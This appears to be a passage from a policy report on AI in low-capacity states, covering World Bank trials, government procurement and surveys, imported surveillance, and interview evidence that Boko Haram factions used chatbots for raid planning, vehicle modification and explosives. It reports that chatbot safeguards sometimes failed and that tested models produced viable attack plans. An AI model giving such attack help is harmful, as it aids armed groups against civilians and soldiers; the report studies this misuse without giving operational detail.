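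AI can also help public services decide where to send scarce supplies or staff. In Sierra Leone, a machine-learning tool for managing the supply of essential medicines increased access to them by 19 per cent, according to the World Bank. An increase of that size would raise the number of patients able to get a medicine from 50 in every 100 to about 60, for example. Such a tool can improve access with the same amount of medicine by sending stock to clinics that are likely to run out, as long as there are vehicles to move it.

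Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to match court cases with mediators, who try to settle disputes without a trial. Court officers used to do the matching by phone and spreadsheet, which could take ten days. The algorithm now suggests a mediator immediately, based on accreditation, availability and past results, and a court officer makes the final decision. The system covers more than 1,500 mediators and more than 10,000 cases a year, and officers assign most cases within a day.

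This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the digital platform it runs on. Replacing phone calls and spreadsheets with one shared database would probably have saved several days by itself. The World Bank also forecasts that the algorithm will raise the share of disputes that mediators resolve by up to 8 per cent. Still, the tool suits a court with limited capacity quite well. It uses records the court already keeps, only a few officers need to learn it, and a bad suggestion is easy to overrule.

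### Chatbots in clinics and classrooms

The tools described so far use predictive AI or similar methods. Trials of generative AI in public services are newer, and their results in health care have been disappointing. The World Bank describes a 2026 trial in Kenyan primary care that randomly assigned groups of patients or staff, rather than individuals, to use a language model or go without. The model checked health workers' decisions and sent them alerts. Workers kept better records and followed guidelines more closely, for example on the choice and dose of drugs, but patients' health did not improve significantly.

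In a Nigerian study, also from 2026, researchers compared a model's advice to health workers with the assessments of doctors at the clinic and with laboratory results. The model did not reliably catch diagnoses that the workers had missed. The workers found its feedback helpful but were poor at telling good advice from bad, so user satisfaction is a weak guide to whether a tool works.

Part of the problem was that the model had only the health worker's written notes to work from. If the worker never asked about a symptom, even an excellent model would have had no basis for identifying the illness. Recording the whole consultation might help, but when researchers in Rwanda tried this, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. The best models available in late 2026 are more capable than the ones in these trials, which should improve the advice but won't make up for missing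 symptoms or poor recordings.

Few good studies exist so far. A review cited by the World Bank found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, but only 17 of them measured effects on patients' health or the quality or cost of care in places with few resources.

Results in schools have been better. In a randomised trial in Nigeria, pupils who used an AI chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the trial's overall test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their third-term exam. These effects are large compared with the average of 0.12 across trials of AI tutoring in five countries, and the World Bank warns that this published average may be too high.

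Those programmes worked best when teachers supervised the pupils. In a Turkish trial, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot and then lost access to it did worse than pupils who had never had one, probably because they had let it do the work. A chatbot can therefore help a teacher do more, but it is much less likely to help where teachers are absent, a common problem in weak states.

### How few of the tests were in fragile states

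Most of these countries were poor but not fragile when the tests took place. Nigeria is hard to classify because armed groups contest only parts of the country.

| Setting at the time of the test | Tests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Phone records in Afghanistan, property values in Kananga | 2 |
| Poor but not fragile | Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh, audits and property values in Senegal, medicines in Sierra Leone, court cases and clinics in Kenya, clinics in Rwanda | 8 |
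| Fragile in parts | Clinics and schools in Nigeria | 2 |

Excluding Nigeria, there are four tests in countries that are poor but not fragile for every one in a fragile state. A broader definition of fragility, such as the OECD's, would change the count.

Counting the tests understates the imbalance, because both tests in clearly fragile states measured only the accuracy of a model's predictions. In Togo, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Kenya, officials used AI in their work, so those tests could reveal low registration, audits that never happened and details entered wrongly. An accuracy test would have missed these problems, which are likely to be worse in a fragile state.

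Insecurity also makes such trials hard to run. The Afghan payroll trial had to leave out the most dangerous places, and a test of an AI tool would probably have to do the same.

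## Government contracts and surveys of officials

Researchers have rarely tested AI in fragile states, but governments there are buying it anyway. To find out what governments around the world were buying, the World Bank gathered more than six million public contracts for its 2026 report. They came from the European Union's tender platform, the Open Contracting Partnership (which collects data on public contracts), and the Bank's own records. The Bank used GPT-5, a language model, to identify the contracts for AI and sort them by type. The resulting dataset, the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), contains 17,865 AI contracts, or about three in every thousand of those gathered.

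### What governments buy

The Bank separates back-office systems, which a few specialists run inside an agency, from front-line systems, which citizens or large numbers of teachers, nurses and other staff use directly. Its published counts cover 15,760 contracts:

| Income group | Back-office contracts | Countries | Average per country | Front-line contracts | Countries | Average per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
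| Low | 338 | 19 | 18 | 36 | 15 | 2 |
| Lower-middle | 1,302 | 48 | 27 | 149 | 31 | 5 |
| Upper-middle | 1,190 | 43 | 28 | 146 | 25 | 6 |
| High | 11,156 | 40 | 279 | 1,443 | 34 | 42 |

Among countries with at least one contract for back-office systems, high-income countries average more than 15 times as many such contracts as low-income ones.

The real gap in use is probably smaller than the gap in contract counts, because European governments have to publish their larger tenders on a single platform, while a ministry in a poor country may publish very little. The averages in the table fit this explanation. Back-office contracts per country rise by only about half between the low-income and upper-middle-income groups, then jump tenfold in the high-income group, where the European records are concentrated. The counts also give a national system the same weight as a small software licence.

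GPT-5's mistakes could matter too, because AI contracts are so rare. Wrongly labelling one ordinary contract in a thousand as AI would add about 6,000 false cases, a third of the total. The table is therefore a better guide to what governments buy than to how much they buy.

In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, governments buy back-office AI mainly to support officials' decisions with predictions, analyse satellite images and maps, and give early warning of dangers such as floods. They buy front-line AI mostly for early warning, farming, transport and biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features.

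Across all countries, 78.5 per cent of the systems use predictive AI or optimisation, which searches for the best way to allocate resources such as patrols or medicines. Another 7.6 per cent use generative AI. About four-fifths of the contracts come from high-income countries, so these percentages mostly describe rich governments, but the Bank reports that predictive AI also dominates in poorer countries.

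This preference makes sense for a low-capacity state. A weather office can run a trained forecasting model on a laptop, even if some villages have no signal. But the warnings still have to reach those villages. A contract shows only that a government agreed to pay for a system. For example, the tax office in Senegal had an algorithm for choosing audits but was less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose.

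### AI that leaves no contract

Contract records can miss some of the AI that governments use. Some systems are donated. Google's Flood Hub, which predicts river floods, is free to 80 countries, many of them developing. In Togo, university researchers supplied the poverty model and the skills to run it. Other AI comes as a new feature in software an office already uses, or in a package a donor paid for. Security agencies may also keep their purchases secret.

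Procurement records could miss some of the AI that governments use. In 2023, nearly 30 per cent of tax authorities in low-income and lower-middle-income countries said in a separate international survey that they had a virtual assistant for taxpayers. Some of these assistants may be simple menus of prepared answers, but AI still seems more common in tax offices than the 185 front-line contracts across all services would imply.

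Contract data probably understate the use of generative AI more than that of predictive AI, because an official can open a free chatbot account without a tender, while a weather office usually has to buy a forecasting system formally. They probably also understate AI surveillance, since governments have more reason to hide it than to hide crop forecasting.

### The obstacles that officials report

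The World Bank also asked governments what prevented them from using AI. It sent its survey to authorities in 129 economies, and digital agencies or their equivalents in 57 answered the core questions. Of those 57 economies, 12 were low-income and 12 were lower-middle-income.

Across the sample, the most common barrier to using AI inside government was the quality and availability of data. Low- and middle-income governments most often cited problems with data, budgets and skilled staff. For services used by the public, poorer governments also cited a lack of training, poor connectivity and weak support for local languages.

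| Finding in early 2026 | Governments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor AI support for local languages is an important barrier | Low-income and lower-middle-income | More than 75% |
| No way of evaluating AI's performance, or only a basic one | Low-income and lower-middle-income | 80% |
| Formal guidelines on staff use of generative AI | Low-income and lower-middle-income | 17%, with another 48% drafting them |
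| Organisation-wide licences for generative AI | Lower-middle-income | 33% |
| Organisation-wide licences for generative AI | Low-income | None |

The sample includes only 12 low-income governments, so one different answer would change that group's result by about eight percentage points. The weakest states are also probably underrepresented, because a government needs a working digital agency, or something like one, to fill in the form.

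Most of the barriers officials reported are missing complements, which supports the complements argument over the simplest version of the skill-shortage argument. But the survey records opinions, and a digital agency has more reason to complain about its budget than about a minister who ignores its advice. Officials are also unlikely to report that their colleagues ignore what a system finds, as happened with the Afghan payroll.

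Most governments in the survey said training would do the most to help them use AI responsibly. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, deputy ministers who received AI training became more supportive of using AI in policy and more likely to put money into digitalisation. Support also rose among their subordinates, who had received no training. However, the results cited by the Bank don't include better services, and officials who become more supportive of AI may be no better at telling good systems from bad ones.

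### Officials' own chatbots

Much government work consists of drafting letters, searching records and applying rules to individual cases, and chatbots can help with all of these. The Bank estimates that public administration has more tasks suited to generative AI than the rest of the economy, and that the difference is especially large in poorer countries. Governments there have bought little generative AI, so many officials who want it have to use their own accounts.

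The surveys give only a rough idea of how many officials use AI. Public First, a research company, produced the *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, with sponsorship from Google. The think tank titled its announcement *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), but the survey covers only ten countries. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan, Brazil, South Africa, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. None is low-income, and results from India or South Africa are a poor guide to AI use by officials in a country such as the Central African Republic.

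A 2024 UNESCO survey covered far more countries but only court workers. Of the 560 judges and other staff surveyed in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI tools in their work, and only 9 per cent had received guidance on how to use them. The sample averages fewer than six people per country, so it can't show how common the practice is in any particular court system, but it does show that some court workers had used AI without guidance.

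Officials need little more than a phone and a signal to use AI unofficially. A clerk can translate a letter or tidy up a report today, without waiting for the ministry to agree a budget. These tasks are similar to the small ones that armed groups can easily do with AI, and they may be how most officials in low-capacity states first benefit from it.

However, the clerk benefits more than the office does. If she keeps her instructions and past work in a private account, they leave with her when she changes jobs. Her manager may not know which decisions relied on the tool, or be able to check them. She may also paste a citizen's tax file or court record into a service run by a foreign company. In a study of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, almost half said they had put sensitive information from their organisation into public AI tools. That figure isn't specific to government, but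 it suggests the risk is real.

Banning private accounts might not help much. The World Bank reports that workers often avoid approved tools that are harder to use, and come to ignore repeated warnings. It suggests that governments find out how staff already use chatbots, since this shows where data might leak and which tasks staff need help with.

Citizens can also ask a foreign chatbot about their own government without involving any official. Researchers working with the Bank asked four leading models about 20 public services in each of 166 countries. The answers were better for countries with more developed online services. They were also better for countries whose main official language is English, even after the researchers adjusted for income and other differences. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong procedure for renewing an identity card, the ministry may get the blame without learning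 what the chatbot said. The Bank recommends that governments publish clear instructions on open web pages, which is cheap and also helps people who don't use AI.

### How dependence on a vendor develops

Buying software can hollow out a ministry if officials lose the ability to judge the work, correct it or give it to somebody else. The purchase alone doesn't do this, and governments everywhere buy routine software such as payroll systems. The World Bank describes how officials can lose this ability, drawing mainly on procurement research and experience with earlier technology. It has not measured how often low-income governments become this dependent on AI vendors.

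A ministry can come to depend on an AI vendor before it signs a contract. A company offers a free pilot, or a donor includes an AI system in a larger package. Staff start to use the system, and it accumulates their records, settings and connections to other databases. By the time the ministry holds a tender, its old process may be gone, and only one bidder may have a system that already works with its files.

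The ministry may also be unable to check whether the system works. An accuracy figure from another country is weak evidence of how well the system handles local records, and some procurement rules prevent officials from seeing the technical details they would need. The survey shows that most poorer governments have little or no way of evaluating AI. They may therefore have to rely on the seller to tell them whether to renew the contract.

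Errors can go unnoticed for years even in a capable state. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system used by the Dutch tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, many of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt. A parliamentary inquiry and public anger led the government to resign in 2021. A low-capacity state might have no inquiry or court to expose a similar mistake.

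Switching vendors then becomes more expensive each year. In an invented example, a ministry pays $80,000 a year for a system, and a rival offers an equally good one for $70,000 a year on a five-year contract. If moving the records and retraining staff costs $50,000, the ministry just breaks even by switching. If the cost of moving later grows to $250,000, the vendor can raise its price by half, to $120,000 a year, without improving the product, and the ministry still wouldn't save money by switching.

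Today's low prices may make this problem easy to overlook. The Bank says AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, and that fees might not keep falling. A ministry could redesign its work around a cheap service and be unable to afford it a few years later.

Budgets can add to the dependence. Governments and donors often fund a large launch and leave little money to maintain the system. AI models become less accurate as conditions change, but they may keep approving or rejecting cases with no obvious sign of trouble. When the ministry has to replace the system, everyone who understands it may work for the contractor. The Bank cites research finding that about one in six information technology projects costs roughly three times its budget, and it expects greater difficulty where staff and data are scarce.

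The contractor that refused to maintain its Afghan identity-records system for the Taliban had this kind of hold, although the system was not AI. An elected government that depended on the same contractor would have been in a similar position if it had missed a payment, lost donor support or come under sanctions.

### When a bought system is better than none

The main reply is that a low-capacity state often has no good system of its own to lose. A ministry that keeps paper records in one building depends on that building, and a few overworked technicians may not protect a local server well. Foreign companies also know how to make apps that work on cheap phones and slow connections, which few ministries can do.

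Foreign companies can help a state keep functioning, as they did in Ukraine. In 2022 its parliament lifted a ban on storing government data in the cloud, on remote computers run by other companies. More than 100 state registries moved to international providers, and services continued even as the war destroyed equipment inside the country.

Ukraine is not a typical low-capacity state, though, because it already had digital registries to move and kept much of its administration working through the war. Its experience is good evidence that foreign hosting can be safer than local hosting, but weaker evidence that a ministry with few technical staff can manage its relationship with a foreign host.

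Building everything at home is rarely a realistic alternative. Even Singapore, which set out to train language models for South-East Asia from scratch, switched to adapting existing open models as better ones appeared. The Bank warns that national models and computing centres attract politicians because they are more visible than cleaning up records or training a small team. A poor country that spends its budget on a national model may get publicity from the launch but still have an incomplete staff register.

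A government can buy a system and still keep some control. The Bank recommends non-exclusive contracts that give the government ownership of its records and settings, in formats another supplier can use. It also recommends small contracts and a permanent internal team with authority over vendors. The team has to know what the office needs and be able to test the results, but it doesn't need to train models.

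These terms are hard for a small low-income country to obtain because it has little bargaining power against a large AI company and lacks staff who could negotiate well. Several governments could buy together, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, combines demand from poorer countries. Estonia, Finland and Iceland already jointly own the system their agencies use to exchange data. The Bank presents joint purchasing of AI as a possibility, not a proven solution.

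### Imported surveillance

Some governments buy AI mainly to watch their citizens. Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, and language software can search far more messages than police could read. According to the World Bank, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other states to import such technology, especially after political unrest.

The number of countries using AI surveillance is uncertain. The usual figure, 75, comes from a 2019 index by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The Bank still used it in 2026, calling it the latest reliable figure, but thinks the true number is probably higher now. The index counts every country that uses the technology, including democracies, and doesn't measure how widely each government uses it or for what purpose.

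The Bank also reports that unrest falls after governments deploy these systems. Its source is *AI-tocracy* (2023) by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local authorities in China bought more facial recognition after unrest and then faced less of it. Those authorities also had police who could act on an identification, reliable electricity, and good records of who people were. An importing state that lacks these may get much less control for its money. Cameras might still help it in the capital, where a few officers can respond, but make no difference in districts the police can't reach.

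Even where surveillance reduces protest, it increases the state's capacity to coerce people, not its capacity to deliver services. Police can use facial recognition to identify people who marched over an unstaffed clinic, but the technology doesn't help the state staff it. If fear stops people from marching, ministers may also hear less about the clinic and feel less pressure to staff it. Recorded protests would then fall while the service stayed the same or got worse.

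State control and public services sometimes support each other. Teachers and health workers need safe roads, and the same fingerprint check can identify a suspect or confirm that a pension is going to the right person. But this overlap can make people avoid the state, as when some Afghans hid their occupations from the identity register. Families elsewhere might stay off an aid register if they thought the police could search it.

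That fear is plausible, because governments do reuse these tools. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used phone tracking developed for counterterrorism to find people who might have been exposed to the virus. Opponents challenged this in court. Many poorer countries have weaker courts and privacy regulators, so their governments might meet little resistance if they changed a tool's purpose in either direction. The Bank says it is still unclear how much surveillance changes people's behaviour in low- and middle-income countries when there is no open repression.

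Biased records can also misdirect the police. Arrest data depend partly on where officers already patrol, so a model trained on them may keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, regardless of where crime actually occurs. A government could see more arrests there and conclude that the model was right, while crime elsewhere went unrecorded.

Citizens can use similar methods to watch the government. In Ukraine, the campaign group Transparency International runs DOZORRO, which uses machine learning to look for suspicious public tenders and passes complaints to regulators and the police. It has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017. Such monitoring depends on governments publishing their contracts, so it would not catch a surveillance system that a security agency bought in secret.

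## Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

Armed groups don't publish contracts or answer surveys, so outsiders have mostly had to judge their use of AI from what the groups post online. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, the first field study of how an active armed group adopted AI. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

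Boko Haram's insurgency began in 2009, and the movement now has two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State. Juelich spoke to former members of both. She had worked on the group for almost a decade by then, but she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

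### When the interviews took place

Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says 2025 and 2026. Juelich (2026) settles the question in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026.

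The earlier dates are when the events people described took place. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, based on an interview with Juelich, reports that the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024 and that only one former fighter could speak about 2025.

Some interviewees were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and the chatbots they had used were much weaker than those available in late 2026. The group also took up chatbots quickly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the first training sessions took place in about 2023. According to Fishman, al-Qaeda and its associates were much slower to take up social media.

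### Trainers, teams and restricted access

Foreign operatives gave ISWAP its first AI lessons, visiting its camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders. Around 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session, and a former member remembered the trainers using a projector to demonstrate the tools. The trainers also handed out laptops, set up accounts and helped with problems afterwards. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that Islamic State operatives gave some of the training online. Former JAS members said their faction had also received AI training, through different jihadist contacts.

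Both factions then created their own AI teams of 5 to 20 people. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that leaders staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including engineers. The teams worked behind the front line. They questioned chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained other commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools.

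Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or a team member, who sent back an answer. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders restricted access to keep oversight, but the arrangement probably also had a practical benefit. If one team answers for everybody, the group needs only a few people who can write a clear question in a language the model handles well, and one place with a connection instead of a phone and a signal in every camp.

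HSToday argues that these teams make the group's ability to use AI more durable than any one member's knowledge. That seems right if the group loses a single specialist. It is less clear whether the teams could manage without the foreign contacts who helped with equipment and payments. Almost all the testimony stops in 2024, so the interviews can't show whether the teams still work as described.

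Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading through the same channels that jihadist groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. The Islamic State runs its provinces as one network, so she infers that its other branches have probably had similar training. The inference is reasonable, but all her interviewees came from one movement in one country.

### What the teams asked

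The former members said they had used AI as a general-purpose adviser to plan attacks, organise supplies, keep their activities secret, maintain vehicles and weapons, and work out what had gone wrong after a raid. Some said it had also helped them make more powerful explosives. Juelich, quoted in the Washington Examiner, calls this an "operational assistant" and argues that it deserves more attention than the catastrophic weapons that dominate public discussion.

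In one of the most detailed accounts, a former commander said his men had seen motorcycles jump in a film and asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches that the army had dug around its bases. In Ingram's retelling in *The Handler Was the App*, the chatbot gave them steps, mechanics adapted the motorcycles, and the riders practised on their own trenches until they could clear them, and then took a base.

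This is the nearest thing in the interviews to a new ability, as opposed to a familiar job done faster. It also shows how much the chatbot left to other people:

| Task described | What AI reportedly supplied | What the group already had |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing trenches | Steps to follow | The idea, mechanics, riders and time to practise |
| Using captured equipment | Identification and advice on upkeep | The equipment and weapons specialists |
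| Planning raids | Suggestions about numbers and coordination | Experienced commanders |
| Reviewing failed attacks | Possible explanations and improvements | Survivors who could say what had happened |

In each row, AI supplied expertise to an organisation that had most of what else it needed. This fits the complements argument at least as well as the skill-shortage one. The AI teams included people who were already specialists, so the pattern also resembles the results of the Kenyan business assistant, which helped only firms that were doing well.

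### Sending 20 fighters instead of 200

A former fighter gave the clearest example of AI changing how the group fought. He said it had once sent 200 men into an attack because it had the strength to do so, and 60 of them were killed. He said AI helped the group learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20, and that it also learned more about coordinating attacks and using smaller units.

Sixty deaths among 200 men is a loss of 30 per cent. At the same rate, a party of 20 would lose six. A group that loses six men in a raid instead of 60 can fight for longer and keep more of its experienced men, even if it wins no more often. But the account gives only the losses. A force of 20 may fail to take a base that 200 would have overrun, so smaller losses alone don't show that the attacks became more effective.

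AI's contribution is also hard to isolate. Losing 60 men would make most commanders reconsider, even without a chatbot. Foreign jihadists introduced the chatbots to ISWAP and might have taught tactics on the same visits, so a former member who remembers better raids after the training could be describing the effect of the trainers rather than the chatbots.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

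Three things make the interviews more believable. Former members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, described similar teams and similar rules about access. Juelich spoke to people about twice each on average, so she would have had chances to go back over points that didn't fit. Many of the details, such as a projector and a list of subscriptions, are also mundane, and someone inventing a story to impress a researcher would probably have made it grander.

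However, the accounts are not fully independent. If several interviewees attended the same training session or worked in the same team, their agreement partly reflects that shared experience. People who knew about the AI teams were also the most useful to interview, so the study can show that such teams existed but not what share of the group's attacks involved them.

People who have left an armed group may differ from those who stay. Nigeria's official exit programme, for example, is meant for people whom military intelligence considers "low risk" (Khalil 2022, based on interviews there). Former members may play down what they did themselves and exaggerate how advanced the group was. Others may have resented the AI teams for taking over decisions, and could understate the group's abilities.

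The interviews also leave out fighters who died, so they probably make chatbots seem more accurate than they were for the group as a whole. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But chatbots sometimes give wrong answers that sound confident, and a fighter killed by following bad technical advice can't be interviewed.

Ingram, who used to lead the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, makes the most basic objection, which is that the study rests on testimony rather than server logs and contains no forensic evidence and no proof that the fighters became measurably more lethal. Much of this is acknowledged in the study, which doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise not have happened.

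One passage of the report seems to go further. ASIS International quotes it as saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single one would have made possible. Interviews can't establish that, because commanders who say they used AI before an operation can't observe the same operation without it.

If ISWAP's raids succeeded more often after the training, that alone would not show how much AI had contributed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four in ten raids succeeded before the training and six in ten afterwards. If newly captured equipment and better drones would have raised the rate to five in ten anyway, AI would account for at most half of the improvement. If the army had also withdrawn from its weakest bases in the same period, making raids harder, AI's share might be larger.

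Researchers could in principle compare areas whose commanders attended the early sessions with areas whose commanders learned later. But ISWAP chose who went first, and probably chose its better commanders. To separate the commanders' ability from the effect of the training, researchers would need records of how each area's raids had gone beforehand.

If a company could identify the teams' accounts, it could check the former members' memories against its records of what the teams asked and when. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted by the Washington Examiner, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine such records with intelligence reports. She says interviews like Juelich's are "not perfect" on their own but could become very valuable alongside other information. Her own research also found that terrorist groups use AI mainly for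 practical support.

### The view that jihadists mainly use AI for propaganda

A year before Juelich's report, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". It cited an April 2025 article saying that ISWAP used AI to edit videos and written messages. But by the former members' accounts, ISWAP had by then been training commanders for about two years.

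The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Outsiders could observe the group's use of AI for propaganda, which is made to be seen, but asking an AI about a broken engine leaves no public trace. Researchers who relied on published material could therefore describe the propaganda accurately and still miss most of the AI use inside the camps. Juelich's interviews could miss the propaganda work, since the former commanders and fighters she met might know little about what the media team did.

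The think tank CSIS gives reasons to expect limited use that don't depend on what outsiders can see. Many terrorist groups are decentralised, divided and short of money, and their members are not usually elite scientists or engineers. Boko Haram is divided, but it seems to have got round the shortage of specialists because outside trainers needed to teach only a small team.

The interviews give more support to CSIS's point about reliable methods. The former members described using AI to improve what they already did, which is close to the gradual change CSIS predicted. They didn't describe abandoning guns, motorcycles and ground assaults for exotic weapons. Some said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional.

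Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, now describes the effect in stronger terms, writing in his editor's note to Juelich's December article that Boko Haram has used AI to "make itself more deadly". The interviews give good reason to think the group wanted this and some reason to think it succeeded, but they do not measure deaths.

Boko Haram may also be a poor guide to other groups, because it has a reputation for adapting unusually quickly and ISWAP had the Islamic State's backing. Supporters of other extremist movements seem to organise more loosely. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found extremists discussing AI in Telegram channels and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. People who share a subscription this way can use the tool but have no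 chain of command to act on its answers.

### What a chatbot can't know

AI has not replaced Boko Haram's human spies. ISS Africa's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes undercover agents who send one another pictures of military and civilian targets over WhatsApp. Many ex-combatants are unhappy with the government's reintegration programme, and some return to the group with fresh information and contacts.

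A chatbot can give general advice on defending a camp, but somebody nearby still has to find out which soldiers at a particular base have gone unpaid this month or which road a patrol took yesterday. Better general advice may make such local knowledge more useful to the group, because a commander with a good plan can do more with an accurate report. If so, AI would increase the group's need for informers.

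The state can also learn from people who leave the group. Former members of an AI team are the people most able to tell an army how it works, and Juelich's study was possible because 27 former members agreed to talk. If a reintegration programme drives former fighters back to the group, the state loses that information and the group gains information about the state.

### How companies and governments responded

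OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it prohibits terrorist activity, designs its systems to refuse requests related to building weapons or facilitating violence, and can close accounts and work with the police when it detects misuse. Anthropic described automated safeguards, teams that investigate threats, and outside partners, and said that no company could deal with the problem alone. Both replies, as reported, describe general policy without confirming or disputing that Boko Haram used the companies' models.

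Interviewees said the chatbots' safeguards had sometimes failed to stop them from getting help with attacks. ASIS International notes that companies told the *New York Times* their protections had improved a good deal since 2024, the year most of the testimony comes from. This is plausible, and Juelich also says the safeguards could have changed since the fighters left.

More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported that 27 leading models fully refused 57 per cent of about 2,500 requests based on real cases. In November the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. Neither test shows what an armed group could do with the answers.

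The tools came from both American and Chinese companies, and *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports calls for the two countries to act together. Juelich similarly argues that one company's strong safeguards do little if users can turn to another company with weak ones.

The Nigerian government and armed forces do not appear to have responded publicly to the study, though Nigerian newspapers such as Leadership covered it. The government and armed forces have few ways to act on it on their own. The accounts are with foreign companies, which Nigeria can ask for help but can't easily compel. Another mobile shutdown like the one in 2013 would inconvenience a team of perhaps a dozen people, but it would also cut off clinics, traders and police posts across the region.

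### A comparison with ministries

According to the podcast notes for *When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026), Boko Haram and other terrorist groups adopted the most advanced AI faster than most governments did. Nobody has measured this directly, but the dates make it plausible for poor countries. In early 2026, none of the 12 low-income governments in the World Bank's survey had an organisation-wide licence for generative AI. By then, according to former members, Boko Haram's factions had received training, appointed specialists and paid for subscriptions.

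Licences are an imperfect comparison, because officials without one may still use free chatbots. The larger difference is that Boko Haram's commanders knew who the specialists were, sent them questions and acted on the replies. Many ministries lack a working process for using AI's answers in decisions, even when they own the software.

Cost is unlikely to explain the difference. At an illustrative $20 a month each, subscriptions for a team of 20 would cost $4,800 a year. A ministry could appoint such a team right away from people who already know the work, and have them answer questions from district offices by phone. This would be close to the small permanent team that the World Bank recommends, and the ministry would not have to train every official at once.

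Some of the duties that slow a ministry down are worth keeping, such as protecting citizens' records, spending public money openly and answering for its mistakes. An armed group can send its most trusted men to a training session and act on whatever they learn, and villagers harmed by a bad decision have nowhere to complain. A ministry that dropped these duties to match the group's speed could repeat the Dutch welfare scandal with no parliament to expose it.

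Although the factions avoided public procurement, they still relied on foreign companies for the models and on foreign contacts for help with training, laptops and payments, much as a ministry might rely on a vendor and a donor. A company could close any accounts it identified, and ISWAP would have to find its own support after a break with the Islamic State.

The uses that former members described were also nearly all military, so they provide little evidence about whether AI would help an armed group take over the work of the state.

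## Records of drone attacks, online fraud and intrusions

Former fighters can describe how their own group used chatbots, but they can't say whether violence changed across a whole country. Conflict databases and crime figures have broader coverage but rarely record whether anyone involved used AI, so they are better evidence of which side is gaining than of the reason.

### A 115-fold rise in drone strikes

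The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* counts 364 drone strikes worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025, a 115-fold rise. It counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one strike over those eight years. The institute based its figures on records from ACLED, which the World Bank also uses for its list of countries in conflict.

The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for most of the rise. In 2025, 57 per cent of strikes took place in Ukraine. Over the whole period, 30.6 per cent took place in Russia, and nearly all of those were Ukrainian attacks. If Russia's share was about the same in 2025, the rest of the world had roughly 5,200 strikes that year, about 14 times the global total for 2018. That is still a large increase, but from a base of only about one strike a day worldwide.

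The number of people killed per drone strike also varies greatly between countries. Since 2018 Ukraine has had almost half of all strikes but 16.5 per cent of the deaths, while Palestine has had 2.6 per cent of strikes and 22 per cent of the deaths. The average strike in Palestine killed about 25 times as many people as the average strike in Ukraine. Sudan, Myanmar and Syria together account for another 30 per cent of deaths, and the Institute for Economics & Peace concludes that drones tend to kill more people per strike in civil wars.

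The 565 armed groups include militaries and criminal networks as well as insurgencies, according to *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* on Vision of Humanity, the institute's website. A group that flew one armed drone in 2019 and never tried again counts as much as the Ukrainian army. The number of states with a recorded strike more than tripled over the period. Goxho (2026) argues that cheap drones have spread to states that previously had none, as well as to armed groups.

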